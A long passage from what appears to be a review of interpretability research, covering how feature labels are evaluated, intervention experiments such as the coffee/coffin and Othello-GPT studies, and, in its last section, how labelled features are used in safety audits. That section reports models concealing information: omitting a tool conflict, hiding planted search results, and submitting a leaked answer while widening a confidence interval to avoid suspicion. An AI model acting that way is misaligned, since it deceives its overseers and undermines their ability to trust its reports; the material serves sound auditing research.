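Even when labelers agree on a name, the name may not predict what activates the feature. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave crowd workers existing labels for 200 neurons in two image models and asked them to mark which images showed the labelled concept. The researchers then correlated these marks with the neurons' activations. Earlier crowd studies had tested only whether a label matched the images that activated a neuron most strongly, whereas this study estimated the correlation across the whole image collection.

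Occasional mistakes by the workers cause surprisingly large problems when a concept is rare. In a trial with clear concepts such as "lizard", workers were wrong about 13% of the time. If ten of 1,000 images show a lizard, a worker with that error rate will mark about nine of the ten, but also about 129 of the other 990. A second opinion helps less than one might expect. If two workers make independent mistakes and both mark an image, the probability that it shows a lizard is

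(0.01 × 0.87²) / (0.01 × 0.87² + 0.99 × 0.13²) ≈ 0.31

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used an image model, SigLIP, to choose informative images and to give a starting estimate of whether each one showed the concept. They compared five automatic labelling methods. The best had an average correlation of 0.19, and the others ranged from 0.12 to 0.16. The best method also used SigLIP to choose its labels, which might have given it an advantage, but it still came first when every image had the same starting estimate.

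These low correlations suggest that short labels describe only a small part of what most of these neurons respond to. The workers' remaining errors probably lowered the correlations, and even a perfect label would score below 1, because yes-or-no marks cannot match differences in activation strength. The study also tested neurons, which tend to be harder to label than SAE features. The workers never chose a label, so the study cannot measure how labelers' interests affect that choice, but it does show what happens when other people use the labels afterwards. As Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge, a crowd may favour simple labels over ones that require specialist knowledge, which non-experts may find harder to apply.

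### One label for many features

Labelers can also give different features the same label. Of the 722 features in the expert-labelled collection that McCann analysed, about 82% shared their label with at least one other feature, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns".

McCann measures the loss in bits. Picking out one feature from 722 takes log₂ 722, or 9.50 bits of information. If N is the number of features and nₐ the number that have label a, the information that a label supplies on average is

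I = log₂ N − Σₐ (nₐ / N) log₂ nₐ

The sum is the uncertainty that remains after someone reads the label. A label that describes only one feature adds nothing to it, because log₂ 1 is 0. "Plural nouns" adds (101 / 722) × log₂ 101, or 0.93 bits. All the labels together add 2.85 bits, so on average a label supplies 6.65 of the 9.50 bits needed, or 70%. The remaining uncertainty is the same as in a choice among about seven equally likely features.

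The calculation assumes that the label is the only clue to which feature someone means, but a researcher who looks up a feature usually knows the model and layer already. The collection combines features from two models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, and more than half of the repeated labels occur in more than one layer, so some of the repetition is harmless. Labels still repeat when each model is considered separately, and they supplied 81% of the information needed to identify a feature in Pythia and only 62% in Gemma. Labels also repeat within a single part of a model. By McCann's count, all ten features labelled "she" came from the same layer and component, as did all nine labelled "he".

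The choice of features is a bigger problem for the argument. The labels come from Sparse Feature Circuits, a project by Samuel Marks and colleagues. The 15 most common labels, such as "plural subjects", "promotes singular verbs" and "she", cover 326 features, and all 15 concern grammatical number or gender. The annotators seem to have worked mainly on features relevant to a few grammatical questions. McCann also says that many of the Gemma features come from the same conceptual area. A random sample from a dictionary would probably contain far fewer features for plural nouns, so 82% is not a good estimate of how many features in a whole dictionary share a label. The reported numbers are also slightly inconsistent, since 470 Gemma features plus 277 Pythia features, minus one duplicate, is 746, not 722.

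In another respect, the method understates the problem because it counts two labels as the same only if they match exactly. For example, it counts "promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" as three different labels.

In optional notes, the annotators recorded some of the differences that their labels left out. They wrote that various "plural nouns" features were active in algebra, in scientific texts or in several languages. Their purposes seem to have guided what they put in the labels. Someone who wants to know how a model chooses between "is" and "are" has good reason to put "plural nouns" in the label and "algebra" in the notes. A researcher studying how it handles mathematics might do the opposite, and both labels could be true. The labels alone cannot confirm this, because people with no interest in grammar might also have found the plural nouns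 more obvious than the algebra.

Whether a shared label causes trouble depends on its use. It helps someone who wants to find every feature related to plural nouns, but misleads someone who reads that a model uses "the plural nouns feature" to choose a verb, since that could refer to any of 101 features. As McCann acknowledges, some of the repetition may also be accurate, because a model can represent the same concept in several layers.

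### Labels that distinguish similar features

McCann expects language models to repeat labels even more than experts do, but did not test this. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, measured something similar for 2,000 features from Llama 3.1 8B. They took the 10% of feature pairs whose directions were least alike and counted how many had labels among the 10% most alike in meaning. If labels were unrelated to directions, about 10% of them would. The share was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels, which GPT-4o-mini wrote, 6.7% for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 3.7% for labels by a model the researchers had trained for the task.

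The default labels for two of the features were "technical terms related to web development and design" and "technical terms related to databases and software development". The trained labeler instead described page layout code for one and code that fills or migrates databases for the other. Overly similar labels therefore come partly from the labeler, and a better labeler can avoid many of them. This measure does not test McCann's prediction directly, because it leaves out features with similar directions, which are the most likely to share a label.

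The trained labeler learned from feedback on whether texts written from its labels activated the feature, which discourages vague labels. GPT-5 had labeled one feature "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'", but a text based on this label did not activate the feature. The trained labeler wrote that the feature responded to film titles containing the word "Hates", and a text with several such titles activated it strongly. But the same text might also activate the feature's neighbours, so this test does not show that a label fits one feature better than another.

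McCann proposes discrimination scoring for that purpose. For each feature, researchers would find the features most often active on the same texts. For each of these neighbours, they would collect pairs of passages in which one passage activates only the original feature and the other activates only the neighbour. A judge who has only the original feature's label would rate how likely each passage is to activate that feature. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher rating to the passage that does activate it.

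Suppose one feature responds to plural nouns in algebra and its neighbour to plural nouns in recipes. A judge given the label "plural nouns" has no reason to prefer an algebra passage to a recipe, so the score should be about 0.5. With the label "plural nouns in algebra", it should be close to 1. The published formula would need a small correction because it counts equal ratings as failures, so a judge who always rated both passages the same would produce a score of 0.

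The test requires 32 comparisons per feature, four pairs for each of eight neighbours. McCann has not yet tried it. The sort of qualification that lowered the detection scores of Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts would raise scores on this test, provided that the judge could apply longer labels correctly.

McCann also suggests a correction that takes less work: dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. The score of a "plural nouns" label would fall from 0.95 to about 0.009. This seems too harsh, since it penalises a true label for describing a common pattern. It would also be easy to evade by rewording the label as "nouns in the plural".

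### Testing the effect of purposes

Discrimination scoring could show that the label "plural nouns" is incomplete, but not why the annotators chose it. To test whether purposes affect labels, researchers could give the same features to several people who study grammar and several who study how models do mathematics. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Colin and colleagues varied their participants' purposes in this way.

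The comparison would need more than one person in each group. Suppose the researchers sorted the labels into categories and found an average kappa of 0.6 between people in the same group. If the average between people in different groups were also 0.6, their purposes would have made no measurable difference. If it were 0.3, their purposes would probably have mattered, unless the groups also differed in skill or training. Randomly assigning people to the two tasks would help rule out such differences.

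Researchers could then test both groups' labels on the same new passages, which would help to separate purpose in selection from purpose in boundary. Both sets of labels should predict activations well if purpose affected only selection, but should differ mainly in borderline cases if it affected boundaries. This test could miss purpose in attribution. To detect that, researchers would have to change the activations and observe what the model does.

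## Intervention experiments on features and circuits

In an intervention, researchers change a feature's activation, leave the rest of the model alone, and compare the outputs with and without the change. Two labels that fit the same passages may predict different changes in the output, so an intervention can provide evidence against a label that observing the feature's activations alone would have confirmed.

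### Changing a feature

Ablation sets a feature's strength to zero, and steering raises or lowers it. If x is the list of activations at one token, d is the feature's direction and f is its strength, researchers can replace x with

x′ = x + (f′ − f) d

where f′ is the strength they want. For a feature with a strength of 3, ablation subtracts 3d, and raising the strength to 30 adds 27d. Researchers also use negative values of f′, which an SAE with ReLU never produces on its own.

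Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that if researchers gave the model the SAE's reconstruction with one feature altered, the output might change because of the reconstruction error, even if the feature did nothing. The formula above avoids this problem by keeping whatever the SAE missed, so it leaves the model unchanged when f′ equals f. The edit can still produce activations that no ordinary text would cause, especially at extreme strengths.

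Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a distinction from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to separate what researchers can establish by observing a model from what they can establish by intervening on it. Their main example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from the activations in a layer, that layer contains information about refusal, but an earlier layer might cause both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations makes the model refuse more often, the activations affect refusal, at least on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that researchers have found the only mechanism for refusal, or that the mechanism will work on new prompts. It is harder still to establish that the model would have refused one particular request if its activations had been different.

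Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the method allowed. The count depends on how literally one takes verbs such as "encodes", and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the use of such verbs may be only a convention of the field.

### Coffee and coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, studied public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, which have about 33,000 automatically labeled features per layer. One feature in layer 29 was labeled "references to coffee". In a text about coffee shops and funerals, it was active on "coff" in both "coffee" and "coffin", which raises the choice between labeling it "coffee" and labeling it "the letters 'coff'".

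The test of the label used the opening "He told me that, at the funeral, five people lowered the". The unmodified model continued with "coffin into the grave". With the feature steered at a coefficient of −20, the model continued with "casket into the ground".

The change from "coffin" to "casket" helps show what the feature represents because the two words mean almost the same thing. Suppressing a feature for coffee should have made little difference to a sentence about a funeral, and suppressing a feature for burial should have made "casket" less likely too. The meaning stayed almost the same while the spelling changed, as we would expect if the label "the letters 'coff'" is correct.

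Another test would have supported the original label. Ronge and colleagues also gave the model the opening "My favorite drink is", which it normally completed with "a margarita". When they raised the same feature to 10 or 20, the model wrote about coffee. Both labels predict this, since "coffee" begins with the same letters. A researcher who already believed the feature was about coffee would probably choose a prompt about drinks and take the result as confirmation. Expectations can therefore influence an intervention through the choice of prompt, much as they influence a detection score through the choice of passages.

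The labeler for the layer 29 feature may have made the mistake because it saw few passages about coffins, which are a rarer topic than coffee. An automatic label could have named both topics, since the one for a feature in layer 1 was "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins".

A second feature, in layer 18, matched its label, "mentions of coffee and related terms", much more closely. It was active in passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and its activation rose with relevance across four groups of sentences, from those about physics and beetles to those about espresso. A coefficient of 2 was enough to change the favourite drink to coffee. With a coefficient of −2, the model described a part of a Swedish breakfast that grows mainly in Brazil as "100% natural" instead of "100% Arabica coffee". This feature may also respond to part of the word "Coffin" when the word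 stands alone. The funeral prompt would be a good test of this, but Ronge and colleagues report that result only for the feature in layer 29.

Other labels failed in similar ways. A feature labelled as being about the word "Morocco" made the model name Morocco instead of Algeria as a country in North Africa. But it was also active on "morsel" and "morals", and when the researchers increased its activation after "My day starts", the model wrote about a morning routine. A feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was also active on "exposure" in the photographic sense, and suppressing it removed the word from a passage about camera settings.

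The strength of the intervention also affects the result. Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee". The table shows how the model completed "My favorite drink is" when the researchers raised each one's activation.

| Coefficient | Feature in layer 6 | Feature in layer 19 | Feature in layer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A margarita, then a mention of coffee | A margarita | A margarita |
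| 5 | The word "coffee" over and over | Fluent text about coffee | A margarita |
| 10 | Broken text about coffee | Fluent text about coffee | Fluent text about coffee |
| 50 | Unreadable | A jumble of coffee words | A few words about coffee, then nonsense |

Someone who tried only a coefficient of 5 would have concluded that the feature in layer 29 had no effect on this prompt. With a feature for tennis, a coefficient of 1 changed the favourite sport in the model's output from baseball to soccer, and only a coefficient of 2 produced tennis.

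Ronge and colleagues chose their examples to look for failures and usually showed one output per setting. They did not compare the features with random directions of the same size. The unmodified model might also have written "casket" with a different random seed, so measuring the probability of both words over many funeral prompts would be a better test. The study gives good reason to check a label before relying on it, but it provides no estimate of how many labels are wrong.

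### Labels based on effects

Ronge and colleagues recommend that safety research focus less on what a feature represents and more on what happens when someone manipulates it. Labels can reflect the same priority if they are based on a feature's effects on the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares such labels with the usual ones, which are based on the examples that activate the feature most strongly.

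They found these effects in two ways. The cheaper method needs no text at all. It multiplies the feature's direction d by W_U, the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

w = W_U LayerNorm(d)

LayerNorm is a rescaling step the model applies before W_U. The direction most promotes the tokens with the highest scores in w and most suppresses those with the lowest. The second method raises the feature while the model processes 32 short random texts, and records which tokens' scores change most. For both methods, GPT-4o mini then wrote a label from the list of tokens.

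The researchers tested each label in two ways. In the input test, another language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output test, the researchers steered the feature and two random features, and a judge had to pick which of the three resulting sets of texts matched the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

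The tests covered 9,600 SAE features from three models and 2,560 neurons from a fourth. Labels based on activating examples did better on the input test, and labels based on effects did better on the output test, often by a wide margin, as much as 15 to 30 percentage points. Labels that combined all three kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests. For Gemma 2, the combined labels scored 6 to 10 points higher than those from the best single method.

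Even so, the best success rate on the output test was about 66% for features of the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. For features of the MLP layers, which contribute to that total, it was 45–50%. These rates are low for a test that only requires picking the matching set of texts from three, when unrelated features produced the other two. The test is also lenient, because a label such as "food" could pass the test for a coffee feature if the other two features were about law and football.

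Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, the label based on effects was more general, and for another 23, the labels described different aspects that made sense together. In the remaining 13 pairs, the labels had no clear connection. Since the sample included only labels that had passed, agreement is probably lower across a whole dictionary.

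In one of their examples, a feature is active in sentences about business and competition and makes the word "war" more likely, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". "Business competition" and "war" both describe the feature accurately, so the choice between them depends on the label's purpose. But an auditor who saw only the label "war" might expect a feature about armed conflict, so a description that includes both is safer when the reader's purpose is unknown.

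Labels based on effects can also reveal what activates a feature. Many features are "dead", meaning inactive throughout a large sample of text, so a labeler has no examples to work from. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the tokens that such features promote or suppress to construct new texts, and these texts activated 62% of the dead features from the residual stream and 9% of those from the MLP layers. Often a start-of-text marker followed by a single token was enough. The method works less well for features that no word describes, such as one that tracks a token's position in the text.

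### Black and white, mine and yours

A label can fail even when the model has the information. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). In the board game Othello, one player places black discs and the other white. Each move traps some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was a list of squares, such as "E6", with no board, colours or rules. Training reduced how often its most likely next move was illegal from 93% to 0.01%.

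Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only add up activations with fixed weights, were wrong at least 20% of the time, little better than they did on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. They concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

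Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes were up to 99.6% accurate, while linear probes for black and white reached only 75% on the same network.

A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. With 1 for black and −1 for white, the disc's colour is

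c = m × t

No weighted sum of m and t gives the right colour in more than three of their four combinations. A linear probe therefore cannot reliably recover the colour from a network that stores m and t separately, but a nonlinear probe can, because it can in effect multiply them.

"Mine" and "yours" also suit the network's task. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that finding a legal move requires knowing only which discs are the player's own. Colour is the obvious category for people because they look at black and white discs, which the network was never shown.

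Interventions alone would not have led to this correction. Li and colleagues changed the activations until their probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single direction to the activations. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors with the first method and 0.10 with the second, compared with 2.72 without intervention. Both methods worked because t is fixed at any point in a game. If Black is about to move, turning a black disc white is the same edit as turning one of "mine" into one of "yours".

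The success of such simple probes in reading the new concepts favoured them, as did evidence from attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Nanda and colleagues found that some heads attended only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's. A network that kept track of the board mainly by colour would have less use for such heads.

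Later work has strengthened the correction. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that the black-and-white linear probe does no better than someone who knows where the players placed their discs but ignores every later flip. Its accuracy of about 75% therefore doesn't show that the network tracks flips in terms of colour. The probe for "mine" and "yours" clearly beats the same kind of baseline. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the work to seven language models and found further evidence that such models learn the board.

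The new labels may not be final either. A separate probe for each square treats "mine on E6" and "mine on D3" as unrelated. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) shows that the network's activations can also be described with one set of vectors for squares and another for ownership, which combine to represent the board. Unlike the separate probes, this description captures the fact that ownership is the same property on every square.

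The first researchers were right that the network contained information about colour, but the categories "black" and "white" misled them about how it was stored. They had no particular interest in colour and probably chose these categories out of habit. Researchers could correct this mistake because anyone can compute the true state of every square and the better concept was already familiar. Researchers who look for "deception" have neither advantage. If their probe fails, the model may lack the concept, or it may divide up the same cases in a way nobody has tried.

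### Names for parts of a circuit

Researchers have also used interventions to name many parts of circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a part's causal relevance, which is whether changing it changes the model's behaviour, from its causal role, which is the operation it performs. A name such as "name mover" is a claim about a part's role, and it usually comes from the task researchers were studying.

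Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", such a head finds the first "Ada" and raises the probability of "Lovelace". In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic identified these heads by testing models on repeated strings of random tokens, where repetition is almost the only cue. In a larger model, they found that some heads that passed this test also matched words with their translations in other languages or followed an abstract pattern in a list of examples. The random-token test had identified the right heads but shown only their simplest behavior.

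Kevin Wang and colleagues described name-mover heads in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how the small model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Some heads attend to this name and copy it to the output, so the researchers called them name movers. The circuit also contains induction heads, which here help detect that "John" has already appeared rather than supply the next word.

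Other heads in the circuit made the correct name less likely, and Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers. Callum McDougall and colleagues later examined one of these heads on ordinary text in *Copy Suppression* (2023). When the model was about to repeat a word from earlier in the text, the head lowered that word's probability, whether or not it was a name. This description accounted for about 77% of the head's effect. The original name was accurate for the sentences about Mary and John but covered only part of what the head did.

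In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2024), Jack Merullo and colleagues found a similar overlap in a larger version of GPT-2. One task was to give the colour of an object from a list. About 78% of the heads in the circuit for this task also belonged to the circuit for names, so researchers who had started with the colour task might have called some of the same heads "colour movers".

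These cases fit Cummins's account of function, in which a part's function depends on the capacity the analyst chose to explain. "Name mover" can accurately describe what a head contributes to one task, but the label is false if a reader takes it to mean that the head moves only names. Hu and colleagues recommend finding the limits of a role by stating the proposed operation and predicting which quantities should change after an intervention and which should stay the same. For a name mover, researchers could replace the names with colours, numbers or invented words and check whether the head still copies the replacements.

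Researchers' choices are even more visible in attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025. An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, which features were active and roughly how much each contributed to other features and to the output. Even after the software removes the weakest connections, many features with similar labels remain. Researchers group these by hand into "supernodes" and name each group.

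In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They grouped the model's features into supernodes such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". When they replaced the "Texas" features with California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the "Texas" group carries information about the state.

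The swap is weaker evidence that the features belong together. It changes the whole group at once, and would work equally well if only a few features mattered for capitals and the others concerned Texan law or sport. A researcher interested in law might put those others in a separate group. Changing the features one at a time would show whether they have the same effect on this prompt, but a different prompt might still justify a different grouping. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples are probably tidier than most.

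### Unused routes and backup parts

An intervention can have exactly the predicted effect and still mislead researchers about how the model normally works. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described one way this can happen, and Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate it with three numbers.

Suppose a layer has three activations, and the model's output is the sum of the second and third. Input A gives activations (2, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while input B gives (0, 0, 0) and an output of 0. The first activation differs between the inputs, but no later part of the model uses it. The second can affect the output but is zero for both inputs. The third accounts for the difference in output.

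Researchers now patch B by copying part of A's activations into it, to find which direction causes the difference. One candidate direction mixes the first and second activations equally. The table compares patching along this direction with patching each activation separately.

| What researchers copy from A into B | B's activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| The first activation | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
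| The second activation | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| The mixed direction | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| The third activation | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching the mixed direction turns B's output into A's by moving information from an activation that doesn't affect the output into one that is normally zero. This result could be mistaken for evidence that the direction causes the model's normal behavior. The direction also distinguishes A from B, so its label could get a high detection score. Testing its two components separately reveals the problem, since neither has any effect alone. The example shows that this mistake is possible, but doesn't show how often it occurs with SAE features.

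Joshi and colleagues draw a related conclusion about steering. If a direction makes a model more polite, researchers can use it to control politeness, but this does not show that the model represents politeness with that direction. The direction may mix several concepts or work by a shortcut.

Othello-GPT may have a second, simpler method of predicting legal moves on nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. Yet when they altered the board directions in 1,000 late positions, the predictions still followed the altered board, with an average of 0.11 errors. This shows that the network can use its representation of the board late in the game, but not that it always needs to.

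Backup parts cause the opposite mistake, because ablating a part may change little even if the model normally relies on it. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers in GPT-2, other heads took over much of the copying, and the model still usually chose the right name. Hu and colleagues cite later work that found this self-repair varies between inputs. A researcher who ablated only the name movers and measured only the answer could wrongly conclude that the label "name mover" was wrong.

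Neuroscientists have encountered both problems. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which temporarily silencing a brain region stopped zebra finches from singing normally, while permanent damage to it impaired their singing only for a while. The sudden silencing had also disrupted other regions that depended on the silenced one. In mice, activity that prepares a movement recovered quickly after researchers silenced one side of the brain, but not after they silenced both. Interpretability researchers can similarly ablate suspected backups together and measure what happens inside the model as well as its final output.

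### How strong the evidence is

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade evidence separately for four types of claim, because the same experiment can be strong evidence for one claim but weak for another.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label describes the feature | The label fits a few chosen passages that activate the feature | It predicts which new passages will activate the feature and which will not | It also holds up against near misses and counterexamples, and tells the feature apart from similar ones |
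| The feature predicts something, such as a false answer | The two go together in the data that researchers used to find the feature | The prediction works on new data and researchers compare it with a suitable alternative | It works in new settings with accurate probabilities, the alternatives had the same information, and researchers have checked for hidden common causes and leaked answers |
| The feature has a role in the model's mechanism | The feature is active at the right time, or the output changes in an experiment without proper controls | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | Researchers have also varied the meaning of the input, controlled for reconstruction error, and tested other routes or the links between parts |
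| The feature can control a behaviour | A few chosen examples succeed | Control improves on a baseline, and researchers check the model's other abilities | Researchers compare it fairly with other methods and measure robustness, side effects and how long the effect lasts |

By these standards, the change from "coffin" to "casket" is only weak evidence about the mechanism, because the experiment had few controls. But the feature's response to "coffin" is a serious counterexample to the label "references to coffee", and one clear counterexample can show that a label is too narrow or wrong. Confirming a label takes many varied tests. The Othello work provides at least moderate evidence that the network uses a representation of the board, because the altered boards had the predicted effect on its moves over 1,000 test cases.

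For controlling a model, how a feature compares with other methods can matter more than its label. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a test in which researchers tried to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. Directions computed directly from the model's activations scored 84.5 on a measure that combined the right language with a relevant answer, while directions based on SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not be the only reason for the gap. Still, a feature labelled "French" could shift a model towards French, as its label suggests, but be less effective than an unlabelled direction.

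## Labels in safety research and model audits

Safety researchers call a feature "safety-relevant" if it seems connected to a way an AI system could cause harm. The category includes features for flattery, scam emails, biological weapons and bugs in code, much as Barsalou's category of things to save from a fire includes both a dog and a stereo. These features may have nothing in common inside the model. People's concerns determine which features belong in the category and lead researchers to search for them.

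### Searching for deception

Templeton and colleagues searched their dictionaries for features related to particular harms. They usually wrote a prompt about a concept, looked up the features that responded most strongly, and used automatic labels to judge them quickly. Many of these features concerned punctuation or single words, so the researchers often used several prompts, kept the features active on all of them, and discarded any also active on contrasting prompts. Claude wrote some of the prompts, on themes such as AIs that pretend to be good.

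The search produced features for sycophantic praise, secrecy, manipulation, "biding time" and "treacherous turns". In AI safety, a treacherous turn is the moment when a system that behaved well while weak turns against people because it has become strong enough. The published examples for that feature concern other things, such as a company that introduces advertisements once its platform dominates, and a prosecutor who breaks a promise after a suspect confesses. "Betrayal after gaining the upper hand" fits these examples equally well, and a lawyer might prefer it. Choosing the AI safety term is purpose in selection. It becomes purpose in attribution if a reader concludes from the label that the model has a special concept of AI systems betraying people, or plans to do so itself.

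Templeton and colleagues were not surprised to find such features, because the model's training data surely included countless stories about betrayal, flatterers and killer robots. They warned against inferring much from the features' existence. They said they had not shown any to be useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be.

One of their experiments came close to a practical use. The researchers asked the model to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although a language model of this type cannot do so. Just before this reply, a feature labelled as representing internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the researchers raised that feature to twice its highest observed value, the model revealed the word and said that it could not forget. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

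The researchers might not have thought to search for internal conflict, so a dictionary can draw attention to features that nobody was looking for. But the experiment used a single prompt and did not establish that the model was in conflict about lying. The same feature might be active whenever a user asks for something impossible, including when the model answers honestly.

### Three readings of an active feature

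When a feature labelled "deception" becomes active, the text may mention deception, the model may recognise that someone else is deceiving, or the model may itself be deceiving. Templeton and colleagues draw a similar distinction between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. An auditor worried about dishonest models may assume the model is lying when the evidence supports only one of the other readings.

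Researchers could separate the readings with cases like these invented ones, for which each reading makes different predictions.

| Invented test case | Feature tracks mentions of deception | Feature tracks deception by others | Feature tracks the model's own deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dictionary entry for "deceive" | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| A story in which a seller hides a car's faulty brakes, with no words for lying | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
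| The model reports that its tests passed after seeing them fail | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| The model repeats a wrong figure that it had no reason to doubt | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

A feature that was active in the first three cases might represent deception in general, so its activation alone would not show who was deceiving whom. To check this, researchers could show the model its own false report about the tests but present it as another assistant's work. If the feature were just as active, its activation would not be specific to the model's own conduct.

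Researchers could also keep the model's words the same and vary the information it receives. The sentence "The tests passed" is honest after a pass, deceptive after a visible failure, and an honest mistake if a software fault displayed a failure as a pass. A feature that tracks the model's own deception should be active only after the visible failure. Researchers could then suppress the feature. If the model now reported the failure, the feature probably helped cause the false report. If the false report remained, the feature might only register that something was untrue, or other parts of the model might have compensated.

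The timing of an activation can also help in interpreting a label. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Descriptions of its activations referred to deception only at the token where it gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported part of this account. It indicated that the model had worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the problem and relied on that more than on the tool's result.

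Whether this was deception depends partly on how one defines the word. The answer was correct for someone checking the arithmetic, but it misled someone checking whether the model reports its tools' results accurately, as its instructions required.

Labels for other internal states have the same ambiguity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used their descriptions to detect whether a model suspected it was being tested. As a control, they examined 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work and found signs of suspicion in two. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the model was processing text about tests and may not have suspected it was in one.

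### Labels in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a new model. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, Anthropic used labelled features to investigate an apparent lie by omission. An automated auditor had given an early version of the model fake search results reporting that Anthropic had shut down its interpretability team amid a scandal. The user could not see these results. The model ignored them and wrote a cheerful summary of progress in interpretability.

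Features labelled "ignoring prompt injections" and "holding back one's true thoughts" were active around this answer. A prompt injection is text planted in a document or search result to manipulate a model. Anthropic concluded that the model had identified the results as a planted attack and that it internally regarded its silence as concealment.

Anthropic also monitored the same features in a random subset of training transcripts. It found the combination again in some of them, including one where the model silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals. In another check, Anthropic had the model continue the original transcript as a document analysing the assistant's behaviour. Of 30 such analyses, 12 mentioned that the answer could be seen as uncooperative or deceptive.

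The checks provide good support for the claim that the model treated the results as an attack, since the analyses often identified them as one. They support the claim about concealment less well, because the analyses show only that the model can recognise the omission as possibly deceptive when asked to comment on it, not that it regarded the omission that way while answering. Neither check tested whether the "holding back" feature contributed to the omission.

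The same card describes a feature labelled "fraud/deception". Its strongest examples included scams in which someone assumed a false identity, but it was also active when users asked the model to play a human character, even in harmless practice for call-centre staff. Anthropic suggested that the model might have been considering whether the role-play was deceptive in order to decide whether to refuse, but could not rule out that the model regarded it as deceptive.

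A third possibility is that the feature responds to pretending to be someone else, whether or not anybody is fooled. A fraud investigator and a drama teacher would count different cases as pretending. In Anthropic's follow-up, the model wrote analyses of the role-play that sometimes referred to "deceptive roleplay", but this does not rule out the broader label. A better test would compare the feature's response to a scam run under the swindler's real name with its response to an actor performing for an audience that knows it is watching a play.

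In April 2026, Anthropic reported a clearer case of concealment by an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had been told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. An overly broad search accidentally returned the answer anyway. The model submitted the leaked number without disclosing the leak, and widened the confidence interval to make it look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features related to strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active as it did so.

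Anthropic compared these labels with descriptions from a verbalizer, a model trained to put activations into words. The descriptions referred to cheating and "plausible deniability". The agreement is some evidence, but the two methods are not fully independent because both interpret the same model's activations. The model's visible reasoning about the interval is stronger evidence and would have justified suspicion without any labels. Anthropic also inferred that the original search was an accident because no concerning features were active at the time. Their absence is weaker evidence because a feature can be inactive even when the model has the information, as the research on absorption showed.

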